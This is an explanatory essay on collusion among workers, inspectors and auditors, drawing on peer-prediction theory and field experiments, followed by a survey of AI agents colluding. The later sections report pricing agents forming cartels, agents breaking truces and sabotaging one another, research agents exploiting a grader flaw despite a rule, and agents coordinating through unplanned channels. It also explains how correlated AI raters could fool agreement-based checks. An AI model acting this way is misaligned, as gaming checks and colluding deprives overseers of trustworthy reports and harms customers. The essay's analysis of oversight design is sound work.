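A truck's engine gives an independent record of when the truck moves, but some work has no such record. Companies pay people online to label images or mark posts as harmful, often to produce training data for AI systems. Since a company doesn't already know the right labels, it can give the same item to several people and reward those who agree, so that each rater checks the others. This is the closest parallel in human workplaces to AI systems that check each other's work.

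Suppose two raters decide whether posts are harmful, and each judges 90 per cent of the posts they read correctly. If both read every post and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82 per cent of posts (both are right on 81 per cent and both are wrong on 1 per cent). If both answer "harmless" every time without reading, they agree on every post, even if one in five is harmful.

If one rater skips the reading while the other works honestly, their answers match only 74 per cent of the time. Honest work is therefore stable if each rater expects it of the other. It is also stable for both to skip the reading, which pays better and takes less effort. They can settle on this without exchanging a message, because "harmless" is the obvious answer to guess.

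Rare harms make the problem worse. If one post in 20 is harmful, a rater who always answers "harmless" agrees with an honest partner 86 per cent of the time, while an honest rater still does so only 82 per cent of the time. Under these assumptions, always answering "harmless" produces more agreement than honest rating, even with an honest partner, whenever harmful posts are rarer than a rater's mistakes. An overseer who asks AI systems to look for rare breaches and rewards them for agreeing would create the same incentive.

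Economists and computer scientists study how to reward honest reports that nobody can verify directly, and call this problem peer prediction. One remedy is to pay raters only for agreement beyond what would occur anyway. The company measures how often two raters give the same answer to the same post, subtracts how often one rater's answer to a post matches the other's answer to a different post, and pays for the difference. The table uses the earlier case in which one post in five is harmful.

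| What the raters do | Agreement on the same post | Agreement on different posts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read | 82% | 62% | 20 points |
| One reads, the other always answers "harmless" | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Both always answer "harmless" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both call a post harmful if its word count is even | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

The formula removes the reward for always giving the same answer and makes honest work worthwhile if the payment covers the effort of reading. But when only one post in 20 is harmful, honest raters earn a difference of just 6 points, so the company has to pay more per point to keep them reading.

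The last row, which assumes that half the posts have an even word count, shows how two raters could still defeat the formula. The formula rewards any information the raters share, even if it is unrelated to harm. Two strangers would have to agree on such a rule in advance, but two copies of one AI model might respond to the same irrelevant feature of a post without any agreement.

Raters who counted words would look better than honest raters in the agreement records. The company could expose the word counters by mixing in posts whose correct labels it already knew, as long as the raters could not tell which posts those were.

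## Field experiments on workers, inspectors and auditors

Raters can cheat without making a deal if they all guess the obvious answer, but a checker who has found out the truth can also take a bribe to hide it. The economist Jean Tirole was the first to model such bribes, in 1986, according to Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*. In this kind of model, a principal, such as the owner of a firm, hires an agent to do the work and a supervisor to report on the agent. The supervisor learns something the owner can't see, and the agent offers the supervisor a share of the gain from hiding it.

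Suppose a contractor could do a job for $900 but bills $1,000 by exaggerating its difficulty, and the supervisor can prove it. An honest report would save the owner $100 and cost the contractor $100. If the owner promises the supervisor $90 for such a report, the contractor can offer $95 to suppress it and still come out $5 ahead. The owner has to offer $100 to match the largest bribe the contractor could gainfully pay. But then the reward uses up everything the report saves, and the owner still has to pay the supervisor's wage.

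Punishing the contractor more severely makes the problem worse. If exposure also brought a fine of $200, the contractor would pay up to $300 to avoid exposure. Kofman and Lawarrée had already argued in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993) that a heavier punishment for the person under supervision raises the bribe that person may offer, and so the cost of keeping the supervisor honest.

### A second supervisor

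The owner can do better by sending two supervisors at the same time. If their reports differ, the one who told the truth can prove it and receives $90, while the liar suffers a penalty worth $60. The contractor has $100 to spend on bribes, or $50 for each supervisor. The table shows what one supervisor gains or loses on top of the normal wage.

| | The other tells the truth | The other lies |
|---|---|---|
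| Tell the truth | $0 | $90 |
| Lie for $50 | −$10 | $50 |

Each supervisor earns more by telling the truth, whatever the other does. To make both lie, the contractor would have to give them at least $90 each, or $180 in total, which is far more than the $100 at stake. Neither supervisor lies, so the owner never has to pay the reward and keeps the $100 minus two wages.

This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one that tempts drivers to stay online during a log-off, except that the owner has set it up on purpose. Like the drivers, the supervisors could escape it if they trusted each other. Each would earn $50 if both lied, so Kofman and Lawarrée stipulate that the supervisors must not be able to communicate, and warn that collusion becomes more likely if the same people meet repeatedly. Kofman and Lawarrée also assume that supervisors never make mistakes, but in practice an honest supervisor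 who misread the evidence would look like a liar.

Sending a second supervisor after only half of the clean reports costs less than sending one every time, but Kofman and Lawarrée showed that it can fail to prevent bribery, however harsh the penalty is. If both supervisors expect each other to take the bribe, neither expects to be caught. A supervisor who doesn't know whether a colleague has already been there weighs the bribe only against the chance of earning the reward. In the example, that chance is one in three, so any bribe above $30 is enough, and the contractor can afford up to about $67 per supervisor.

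Telling all supervisors whether they are first or second doesn't help. The second will demand $90, but the first can foresee that the contractor will pay it, and so will settle for almost nothing.

The solution is to tell the second supervisor only some of the time that another supervisor went first, and to keep the contractor from knowing when. A second supervisor who is told this knows that the first one lied and can collect $90 by reporting it, so the first supervisor risks punishment. If the owner informs the second supervisor half of the time and the penalty is worth $220, a supervisor who has been told nothing will want at least $62 to lie, while the contractor can't afford more than $60. Kofman and Lawarrée suggested the method for organisations such as the American tax service, whose confidential files make it nearly impossible for outsiders to investigate misconduct.

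Some supervisors would refuse a bribe without being paid to, but the owner doesn't know which ones. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), by the same two economists, points out that an owner who pays for honesty has to pay these supervisors too, and so must decide whether to deter collusion or tolerate some of it.

### Fruit pickers who held back

Workers can hold back effort together without anyone offering a bribe. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, studied pickers on a British fruit farm. The farm at first paid pickers according to their output relative to their co-workers', so anyone who worked faster reduced the others' pay.

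Suppose ten pickers each pick 10 kilos an hour, and the farm pays each of them $10 an hour times their own output divided by the group's average output. Everyone earns $10 an hour. If one of them speeds up to 15 kilos, the average rises to 10.5, so the fast picker earns $14.29 and the other nine earn $9.52. If all ten speed up to 15 kilos, each earns $10 again but picks 50% more. Each picker has a reason to speed up, but the group is better off if nobody does.

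The farm later switched to piece rates, under which one picker's speed had no effect on anyone else's pay. The average picker's productivity was at least 50 per cent higher under piece rates. The economists concluded that pickers on relative pay had worked more slowly because they gave some weight to the harm their speed did to others, especially when they worked alongside friends. Under piece rates, working near friends made no difference to productivity.

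The pickers held back only when they and their coworkers could see each other. People acting out of pure kindness would also hold back unobserved, so Bandiera and colleagues rejected altruism as the motive. The pickers' behaviour looks more like tacit collusion, in which each person works slowly as long as they can see the others doing the same. Personnel records can't show whether the pickers also talked about it.

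The farm stopped tying one picker's pay to another's speed, which was close to the experiment Donald Roy had thought necessary to explain the output ceiling in his machine shop. Piece rates alone don't stop workers from holding back, though, since Roy's operators did so under piece rates because they feared rate cuts.

The farm changed the pay scheme for its whole workforce instead of assigning workers to schemes at random, so something else, such as riper fruit later in the season, could in principle have raised output. But riper fruit would not explain why the pickers' restraint depended on friendship and on being able to see one another. The pickers' conditions also differ from those of app or warehouse workers. A formula set the pickers' pay, as software sets a driver's, but few drivers or scanner operators can watch their colleagues work.

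However, in a later study of work in which one person's effort had no effect on anyone else's pay, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2010) found that people were more productive next to friends who were more able than they were.

### Nurses and the time clock

Village health posts in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, India, are supposed to open six days a week. A survey in 2002–03 found them closed 56 per cent of the time, usually because the nurse had not come. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo, 2008) describes how the local charity Seva Mandir and the district government tried to reduce these absences with time clocks.

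The charity fixed a register to the wall of each health post and supplied a machine that stamped the date and time, with a lock and a password to prevent tampering. The nurse had to sign and stamp the register at 9 a.m., around midday and at 3 p.m. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and one who did so for a second month would face suspension. The charity compiled the records, but the government's health centres, to which the nurses reported, decided which absences to excuse and deducted the pay.

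The researchers ran two experiments. In the first, they randomly chose 33 single-nurse posts to monitor on Mondays and left 39 others unmonitored for comparison. In the second, they chose 16 of 28 two-nurse posts and monitored the more recently hired nurse three days a week. Field officers measured attendance by visiting the posts unannounced and photographing the nurse if they found her, rather than relying on the stamps. The table shows how often single nurses were present on Mondays.

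| Period | Monitored nurses | Comparison nurses |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |
| July 2007 | about 25% | about 35% |

The gain was large at first, averaged about zero over the next eight months, and had become a small deficit by the end. The estimate of the early gain, 28 percentage points, is imprecise (standard error 15) because visits to the comparison posts only began in September 2006. In the second experiment, nurses kept up their attendance for longer, but the gain also disappeared. Over 60 per cent of them were present on monitored days in May 2006, but by July 2007 this had fallen to about 30 per cent, the same as at the comparison posts.

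Most of this did not show in the official records. The number of stamped days fell, but recorded absences did not rise. Instead, nurses claimed more "exempt days", on which official duties kept them away from the post, and more days on which the machine did not work.

When a penalty applies only above a threshold, a few exemptions can cancel it entirely. A nurse who attends three of 12 monitored days in a month has missed nine, which is more than half, and should lose nine days' pay. If the health centre excuses three of those absences, they count as attendance. The nurse has then missed six days, exactly half, and loses nothing.

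Broken machines were one way individual nurses gamed the system. A nurse with a faulty machine did not have to stamp the register, and the charity could replace the machine only if it found her at her post. Some machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall, and nurses told the charity they would do this. From September 2007, the charity required nurses to bring a broken machine to a nearby office and collect it within three days.

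A nurse could not obtain exempt days without help from the health centre, whose officials could check any claim. Banerjee and colleagues asked these officials for their own lists but did not get them. They found that the number of official meetings had not risen. The increase in exempt days came from "surveys", "immunization work" and other field duties that nobody could verify. Either the officials were giving nurses excuses, or the nurses were inventing them and the officials were accepting them.

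Banerjee and colleagues regard the two explanations as essentially equivalent, and they were for the patients. The difference matters to an overseer who wants to prevent a recurrence. Separating the officials from the nurses might have helped if the officials had agreed to provide excuses, but if they merely failed to object, there was no agreement to break up. The researchers found no evidence of payments. They think the officials were under pressure from the nurses to get rid of the scheme but would have been embarrassed to cancel one that asked nurses to turn up only half of the time. Granting exemptions kept the scheme officially in place and gave the head of the district no grounds for disciplining anyone.

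Assigning the clocks by lot let the researchers separate the effect of the clocks from other changes. Attendance in the district varies with the season, and it also changed at the unmonitored posts during the experiment. Interviews with monitored nurses could not have shown how often they would have come to work without a clock. The lottery results did not show why the effect faded, so the researchers also needed the registers, the smashed machines and conversations with the people involved.

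Even while the clocks were working, they did not bring in more patients. An open post had, on average, fewer than one patient at any given time. Villagers may have given up on the public system, or a few months may have been too short for them to notice the change. Either way, the scheme raised attendance, which was what it measured, without increasing the amount of care.

Seva Mandir had more success in its own village schools, where 44 per cent of teachers had been absent. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, it gave each teacher a camera with a tamper-proof clock to photograph the class at the start and end of the day, and paid teachers for the days the camera recorded. Absence fell by half. The teachers may have been easier to discipline because they worked for a charity rather than the state, but it was also the case that nobody who could excuse their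 absences had a reason to do so.

*Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, concludes from the nurses' case that supervisors with any discretion over incentives will quickly undermine them. That may be too sweeping. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent them from colluding with workers, provided that collusion reduces the organisation's total output. The officials in Udaipur had discretion but apparently little to gain from better attendance.

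Like software supervision, the Udaipur scheme used a machine to take the measurement and a fixed rule to compare it with a target. It differed in the last step, where people decided which absences counted, as Amazon's warehouse managers do when they excuse a gap between scans.

### Fingerprint readers in Karnataka

The southern Indian state of Karnataka made attendance records harder to fake. Its health department had found that only 43 per cent of staff, and 36 per cent of doctors, were present at any time, according to *Deal with the Devil* (Hanna and Dhaliwal, 2014). The department gave 140 of 322 health centres, chosen at random, a device that read each employee's thumbprint at the start and end of the day. The other 182 kept their paper registers.

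Dhaliwal and Hanna (2016), in *The devil is in the details*, found that staff presence rose by 15 per cent, or about six percentage points from a starting level of 43 per cent. The gain came mainly from lower-level staff, and doctors improved least. Fewer babies were born underweight, so the readers seem to have benefited patients, unlike the clocks in Udaipur.

The government now had accurate, real-time attendance data but made little use of it to enforce its own rules on leave and pay. Dhaliwal and Hanna attribute this to practical difficulties and to a "not unrealistic" fear that staff, above all doctors, would protest or leave. Doctors who could easily find work elsewhere had leverage over the government without colluding with anyone. Staff did not need to falsify records, because the government did not act on them. J-PAL's *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring* reports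 that the state eventually ended the programme.

In February 2026 Karnataka's health department announced a new attendance scheme for doctors in government hospitals. Facial recognition would record their attendance, and their salaries would depend on the verified days and hours. Annapurna (2026), in *Karnataka to link Govt doctors' salaries to facial recognition attendance*, reports complaints that doctors had registered with the existing biometric system and then left. Tying salaries directly to the attendance record would remove the step at which both earlier schemes failed, unless officials can still grant exemptions.

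### Auditors paid by the plants they inspect

In Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, factories with high pollution potential have had to submit an annual environmental audit since 1996. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. In Tirole's terms, the regulator is the principal, the factory the agent and the auditor the supervisor. The factory can hire an auditor with a reputation for leniency instead of paying a secret bribe.

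Under the existing safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, an audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licences. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while carrying one out properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so the auditors had evidently left out some of the measurements.

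In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguish between paying a supervisor to misreport findings and paying the supervisor not to monitor. In their model, the principal can ignore the second kind if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. In Gujarat, monitoring was expensive, and auditors who skipped it could charge less.

Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, but these interviews did not establish how large the problem was or what would fix it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) investigated both questions in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new audit system for two years.

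In the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random instead of letting it choose one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the report contained. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy but still averaged 45,000 rupees per audit. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

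Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories still under the old system, without warning the auditors. They found 56 per cent of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported about 85 per cent. The auditors had also avoided making the factories look too clean. The limit for dust and soot from boiler chimneys is 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and 73 per cent of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. Only 19 per cent of the colleges' readings fell in that range, and 59 per cent were above the limit.

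The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. The gap between what auditors reported and what the colleges measured shrank from 29 percentage points to about five. Some auditors still altered their figures slightly. Under the new system, 39 per cent of their dust and soot readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings.

The best evidence that the rules, rather than the auditors' character, made the difference comes from audit firms that worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. Because a lottery assigned the factories, the two groups differed at the start only by chance, so dirtier factories are unlikely to explain the result. Interviewing auditors about how they would report under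 other rules would not have shown what they would actually do.

The factories in the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories in the old system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extreme values at factories in the old system contributed to the result. Reducing their influence cut the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had reasons to think the values were genuine.

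Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so the dirtiest factories had the most to lose from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten. Health officials in Rajasthan and Karnataka also had information they could have acted on, but staff there had little reason to expect the officials to use it.

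The researchers changed several rules at once, so the lottery can't show which of them mattered. They thought the rules reinforced each other, because a factory that picks its own auditor can reward leniency with repeat business, and an auditor whose work isn't checked can keep a higher fee without measuring properly. The higher fee alone is unlikely to explain the result, since they estimated that proper measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than before, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

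The timing offers some evidence about the effects of the separate parts. The pollution levels that auditors reported had been falling, but they jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. The researchers did not assign this change at random, so something else could have caused the jump. The repeat visits also seem to have had their own effect. Toward the end of the experiment, auditors who had recently had a reading checked at a factory under the old system became more accurate at other such factories, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too.

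In Gujarat, people took the readings by hand, and no software supervised anyone. The audits still come closer than the time clocks to an arrangement in which one AI system checks another, because the auditor's whole job was to report on someone else's conduct. The reforms depended on the engineering colleges, just as Kofman and Lawarrée's owner depends on the second supervisor. Duflo and colleagues treated the colleges' readings as the truth. The colleges were licensed for a different class of factory, so they could not hope for business from the ones they checked, and the factories did not know when the colleges would visit. If some factories paid the colleges anyway, the true rate of false reporting was higher than the researchers measured.

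## Experiments and incidents with groups of AI agents

Factories in Gujarat kept their auditors lenient with the prospect of repeat business, and the prospect of future profits can similarly keep competing sellers from undercutting one another. If each seller keeps its price high only as long as the others do, one that cuts its price now loses the chance to charge high prices later. Pricing is also a convenient test for collusion among AI agents, because economists can calculate what competitors would charge and what a cartel would charge.

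### How patient a cartel has to be

Suppose two sellers each earn C per period when both charge a high price, and N when they compete. If one undercuts the other, it earns D for one period. The other then stops cooperating, and both earn N in every later period. Whether undercutting is more profitable depends on the seller's patience, δ, the value today of a dollar earned next period.

Colluding forever is worth C/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). The first is at least as large as the second if

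δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

Suppose a seller earns 18 by undercutting, 10 by colluding and 4 by competing. If it undercuts, it gains 8 once and then loses 6 in every later period. The formula gives 8/14, so collusion can last if a dollar next period is worth at least 57 cents today.

| Patience (δ) | Value of colluding | Value of undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.57 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
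| 0.80 | 50.0 | 34.0 |

Larger cartels need more patience. Suppose the sellers offer identical goods, the cheapest seller gets every customer, and competition drives profits to zero. A seller that undercuts the cartel's price by a cent earns almost the whole profit instead of its share. The required patience is 1 − 1/n for n sellers, which is 0.5 for two, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight.

The formula assumes that sellers notice undercutting at once and don't know when the game will end. If they knew which period was last, they would all undercut in it, because nobody could punish them afterward. They would then have nothing to lose by undercutting in the period before, and so on back to the first. The formula also gives only the conditions under which collusion can last. Patient sellers may still compete, and sellers that can't talk need another way to reach a high price.

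### Programs that set prices

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three other economists showed that simple learning programs can collude on prices without being told to. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices, estimates what each one earns in a given situation, and increasingly chooses the one with the highest estimate. After long practice, the programs' prices were higher than they would have been under competition. The programs also responded to a price cut with cuts of their own, which they gradually reversed over several periods.

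*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; last revised August 2026) gives two reasons to doubt that this would happen in a real market: the programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them. The researchers repeated the experiment with language models because these need no separate training for each market.

In each run, two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw both agents' prices over the last 100 periods, its own sales and earnings, and notes it had written the period before. It did not know the demand formula or that its competitor was a computer program, and the two could communicate only through their prices. Each agent had instructions to maximise its user's long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

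The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first added that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The second added that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first, sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose. The agents given the first version already knew that undercutting sells more. When the researchers asked fresh copies whether it does, the copies said yes 20 times out of 20.

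In this market, a seller earns about 22 per period under competition and 34 if both charge the monopoly price. A seller that undercut a partner charging the monopoly price could earn at most about 41, by the paper's demand formula. The patience required is therefore about 0.39, so even fairly short-sighted sellers could sustain the cartel.

Human subjects in laboratory experiments collude less when later profits count for less. But when Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price hardly changed (1.685 against 1.689, for a product that cost 1 to make). This may be because the instruction did not say how strong the preference should be, and a mild one would leave an agent's patience far above 0.39.

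The agents reacted only slightly to each other's price cuts. In the high-price runs, if one agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by about one cent in the next period, and eventually by about two cents if the first cut lasted. With a response that mild, a seller that undercut the monopoly price would go on earning about 39 per period, still more than 34. Unless large cuts provoked a much stronger reaction than ordinary ones, actual punishment can't have kept prices up.

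The agents seem to have kept prices high partly because they expected to be punished for undercutting. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound their runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about a twelfth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that can't explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

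In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the high-price version with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. Agents can also divide up a market instead of raising its price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several goods to sell and ended up splitting the goods between themselves.

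All these agents did what their owners had asked. High prices hurt customers and may get the owners into legal trouble, but they raise the owners' profits. Unlike drivers who log off together, the agents were therefore not colluding against the party they worked for. The experiments are good evidence that language models can coordinate without exchanging messages, but they don't show whether models would do so against an overseer's wishes.

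An owner who objected to collusion might have trouble finding out about it. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion. It replied that it would not and that price-fixing was illegal, although the model behind that answer belonged to the same family as the ones that had kept prices high.

### Agents that talk and agents that think alike

More than two agents can also reach an agreement quickly if they can talk. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. "A price war just burns everyone's margin," one wrote in the first round. When Anthropic removed every direct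 channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the cent by reading a public board of listings.

The messages clearly show that the agents made an agreement. Matching prices are weaker evidence of one, because sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price if they competed as hard as they could. The gap between the matched price and the wholesale price would help distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic does not report it.

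Agents built on one model may also choose the same price because they reason in the same way. Anthropic found such correlated behaviour in other settings. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 gave their own working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In more than one run, agents free to write a story on any subject repeatedly called it "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and they ran into similar failures even though they could have warned one another.

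Agents that behave alike can cause problems without any ill intent. In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. They had no way to coordinate, but they all began sending repeated requests at high speed. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. An overseer who saw only the traffic might suspect a coordinated attack.

Similar agents did not reliably cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate adopted the same strategy and then all defected at once, which lowered everyone's reward. Copies of one model also fought when their instructions conflicted. Anthropic told three copies to each convert the same program into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model it tested, the copies soon took the others for saboteurs and began to sabotage them in return.

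The outcome of these fights depended on the model. Anthropic ran 120 with each, and 98 per cent of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most of those with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or did not end. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents arranged a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their user had set them. One agent planned to propose measurements that looked neutral but would probably favour its own language.

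The contest is a rare example of agents agreeing to set aside their instructions. It's debatable whether they acted against their users' interests, since an endless fight over the program would have helped none of those users. The agents also didn't hide what they were doing, and in many of the truces they left written explanations of the conflict and asked for a person to step in.

Groups of agents also had trouble using information that only one member had. Anthropic gave four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and these pointed to the right option when combined. Groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost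 always right. Several copies of a model that review the same work may therefore agree on a mistake that one of them had the evidence to correct.

### Cartels in a simulated business

The pricing games involved little besides setting a price. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gives models a whole business to run. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several models each manage a simulated vending machine at the same location and can e-mail one another. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena.

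Anthropic later reported that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in standing up to hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour in the model. It left this training out of the next version, Opus 4.8, and described the finding in that model's system card, a technical report published with the model.

Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that the lying, threats and illegal cartels then disappeared. Andon Labs, which ran the tests, reported a more modest improvement. According to its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model no longer showed its predecessors' deceptive and power-seeking conduct, but it still fixed prices, though less often. In one case it agreed to a deal and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It also warned competitors that they would lose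 a price war if they left the agreed price.

Opus 4.8 was also worse at business than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Its weaker negotiating alone might have led it to form fewer cartels. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training. But some price-fixing remained after the training was dropped, so the training was probably not the only source.

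When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it mostly cited the risk of punishment, in one case reasoning that colluding was "risky and probably against the rules". An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. A model that avoids collusion for fear of punishment may collude when it expects none. However, Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation, and it might have behaved differently if it had believed that real customers would pay.

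The improvement did not carry over to the next models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Arena and was the only one of the three to start price collusion. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

The agents formed these cartels more easily than they kept them. In a contest Andon Labs published in August 2026, three newer models began coordinating prices after learning that they would share a busy street in San Francisco. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined such schemes and then broke 11 truces across all the runs,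 while GPT broke two and the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke one.

Opus 5 broke the most deals and finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It may have profited from free riding, like a driver who stays online during a log-off, or it may have run its machine better. The simulation also ended after a year, which made later punishment less of a threat than the formula for patience assumes. The agents' talk of cooperation did not reliably predict what they did next. Opus 5 once recognised that price-fixing could violate American competition law, but later proposed a minimum price anyway.

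### A hundred mathematicians

Unlike the vending agents, which had a goal and few rules, the agents in a Google DeepMind case study had an explicit rule against cheating, and some of them broke it. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* describes 100 agents, based on the company's Gemini 3.1 Pro model, that DeepMind asked to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, give detailed accounts.

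An automatic grader checked each proof, and the system added every proof it accepted to a shared library that the agents could read. The agents could also post on a public board and send private messages. Their instructions said the system would detect any attempt to get round the grader and give no credit for it. DeepMind had set out to study how the agents collaborated, not whether they would cheat.

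In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 of the 71 problems honestly, about one every 90 seconds. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader. False proofs that used the flaw went into the library like any others, and agents looking there for ideas found them and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the grader had marked the remaining 34 problems as solved, an average of one every 48 seconds. The group contained four kinds of agents.

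| Group | Share of agents | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5% | Refused at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused, and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed the flaw |

The 14 per cent in The Next Web's headline combines the exploiters and the converts as a share of all the agents, including those that never noticed the flaw and so had no chance to resist it. Of the 38 that knew about it, 14 (37 per cent) cheated. The other 24 refused, even though nobody had asked them to police their peers.

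The converts gave several motives in their written reasoning. Some had seen false proofs enter the library without consequences, and one concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Others pointed to the rules of the run, which permanently awarded each problem to the first agent to submit an accepted proof. An honest agent could therefore lose a problem it was working on to a cheat that had put in a fraction of the effort. As the supply of problems shrank, one convert told itself to speed up its cheating.

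The agents' stated reasons may not be their real ones, but they fit what the agents could see. They also suggest that the agents were competing more than conspiring. An agent that had read a false proof could write the next one without help, and each problem it took was no longer available to the other cheating agents. In the terms used for human workers, the agents shared know-how, but most did so unintentionally and without needing to agree on anything, because the system published each accepted proof.

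The whistleblowers tried several ways to stop it. One checked the library, worked out what had happened and wrote to three others that they had been "swindled". Another confirmed the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left the run. Others stopped working in protest, suggested repairs or demanded that the organisers reopen the problems. Some of the converts also reported the flaw while using it.

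The agents sent many of these complaints to a feedback channel that they believed reached the organisers directly. Nobody was reading it, and the researchers saw the messages only afterwards. The agents themselves could not dispute a proof or remove it from the library. The episode also happened so quickly that a person who checked the channel once an hour could have missed it entirely.

According to The Next Web, cheating also appeared in other, independent runs, but the exact shares in each group come from one model working on one kind of task. One whistleblower also guessed that the problems were a test of its honesty, and agents that suspect they are being tested may behave better.

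The Next Web concludes that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating and would only have prevented the agents from exposing it. The second claim is convincing, because the whistleblowers found the false proofs in the same library as the cheats did. The first claim goes too far, because without the library, only the agent that discovered the flaw could have used it, unless others discovered it themselves.

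### Channels nobody had planned

Unlike DeepMind's agents, which had been given ways to communicate, the agents in several 2026 incidents communicated in ways their developers had not intended. According to Clark, OpenAI agents left about 18,000 posts on a public website in mid-June, exchanging answers and advice about a task. At a security conference in August, OpenAI presented a second case, described by Anderson, in which its agents coordinated through an unplanned channel during a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. The same week, the UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs.

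OpenAI has acknowledged the first incident, which leaves little doubt about where the posts came from. The causes of the Hugging Face attack are less certain. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of its monitoring for the tests that led to the attack, and the models it used were less likely than usual to refuse such work. The attack is therefore poor evidence of what agents would do under normal supervision. When Anderson wrote in late August, it was also unclear how much training in good conduct the models had received, and outside investigations were still under way.

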